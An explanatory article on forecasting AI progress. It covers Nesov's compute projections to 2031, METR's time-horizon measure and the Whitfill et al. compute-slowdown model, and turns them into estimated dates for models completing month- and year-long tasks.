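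In 2026 he made more detailed projections from estimates of how much power the leading AI companies will have. He assumed that each training run lasts three months at 40% utilization and uses 8-bit arithmetic.

| Year of the model | Power used for pre-training | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | about 60 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | about 300 |
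| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | about 1,000 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | about 4,000 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | about 5,000 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | about 10,000 |

Nesov's forecast therefore puts a 2e29 FLOP training run about a year later than Epoch AI's 2024 analysis does. He assumes almost twice as much power as Epoch AI's 6 GW but a run less than half as long, so the two forecasts are closer than their power figures suggest.

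Compute growth in the table slows after 2028, from about 3.9-fold a year to about 2.2-fold. Compute rises about 15-fold in the two years from 2026 to 2028, then 11-fold in the following three. The starting point is uncertain because it matches the higher of the two estimates for Claude Mythos. The later figures depend on each company's power growing from about 10 GW in late 2027 to 40 GW in 2030.

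Nesov also expects the later runs to use their compute less efficiently. He assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique data, about half of them text. The best design for the 2031 run would use 15 times as many, so he assumes it would repeat the data almost four times and use a model four times larger than otherwise needed.

### What a compute slowdown would do to AI progress

To turn these projections into forecasts of AI progress, researchers need a measure of ability that can keep rising for years. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced one called the time horizon. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds and GPT-5's was about three hours.

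Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the observation that both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had grown exponentially for years. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, extra compute helps in two ways. It makes the training run larger, and it pays for experiments that lead to better algorithms. After a short adjustment period,

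growth in time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. The constant s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute increases by 1% and algorithms stay the same, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when compute for experiments increases by 1%. If both constants stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

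Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r. With these values, a hundredfold increase in training compute alone would make the time horizon about 8 times longer. If compute for experiments also grew a hundredfold and research staff kept pace, the horizon would be about 60 times longer. A developer that expanded its final runs at the expense of its experiments would therefore lose most of the benefit of a compute build-up.

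They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, one developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose roughly as a power law across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The fit explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

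Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring them to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time would lengthen the delay to seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach easier ones before compute growth slows. If returns also diminish, as the flattening suggests, even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

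Progress may slow some time after compute growth does. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use new clusters well, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have.

### Faster progress while chip sales slowed

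The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the earlier trend. Public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long in a new, harder set with checkable answers. Meanwhile, annual growth in chip sales had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

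The two trends conflict less than they seem to, because sales include chips for every company and purpose. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so at least one leading developer had no slowdown. Chips have also improved in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. This could matter for training too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each task.

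Even so, growth in compute cannot easily explain the faster pace. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed growth of about fifteenfold a year to shorten the doubling time from seven months to 3.6.

Post-training is one likely cause of the faster improvement in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that on three of four measures, reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

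*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. This had not happened by November, though the prediction also covers 2027. The pace in the new report, a doubling every 3.6 months, equals the tenfold yearly increase in the essay's title.

AI models may also be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra compute as the reason and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't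 check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This result matters for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes that compute limits the search for better algorithms and that extra research labour makes little difference. They say the model no longer applies if AI researchers can speed up progress without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks a bottleneck may appear later, perhaps because some algorithms can be discovered only at larger scales.

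A less dramatic explanation is that one developer made an unusually large jump in compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested this for Claude Mythos and noted that such a jump might be impossible to sustain. This explanation fits the high estimate of Mythos's training compute but is harder to reconcile with METR's finding about Anthropic.

### From a compute date to a capability date

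To combine these results, a forecaster can first project how fast a developer's compute will grow and convert that into a growth rate for time horizons. The forecaster then counts the doublings between current models and the ability in question, and adds time for testing and release.

The table does this for tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours), starting from 27 hours in November 2026. It assumes the current pace corresponds to fourfold annual growth in compute and that Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule holds. The dates already refer to released models, because the calculation uses public ones.

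| Annual growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 2027 | 2028 |
| 2 times | 7.2 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| 1.4 times (Nesov's rate once budgets stop growing) | 14.8 months | 2030 | 2034 |

Each row applies its growth rate immediately, so the timing in the lower two is pessimistic. If compute keeps growing fourfold until 2028, a model would complete month-long tasks before any slowdown began. The slowdown would matter much more for tasks that take a person several years.

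Another way to forecast is by analogy with existing models. A commenter on Nesov's 2026 projections estimates that the 2028 model will have about 20 times the 2026 model's effective compute. Dividing the 2026 model's compute by the same factor gives about 6e25 FLOP, which the commenter associates with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2028 model might then surpass Claude Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses those earlier models. This method needs no benchmark, but developers have disclosed none of the compute figures it relies on.

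The weakest part of both methods is the link between compute and algorithms. Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially, but so have staff numbers and revenue at the leading companies. These trends alone can't show that one caused another, or what would happen if only one slowed. The Llama and Qwen tests measure the direct effect of training compute, but not how far algorithmic progress depends on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 37. At the low end, a compute slowdown would remove much of the growth in effective compute. At the high end, algorithms could still drive rapid progress for as long as they kept improving at that rate.

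The last step, from a time horizon to useful work, is also uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that models could handle only much shorter tasks in real research, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of when models will complete month-long software tasks could therefore be right even if models still fail at much shorter tasks in other jobs.
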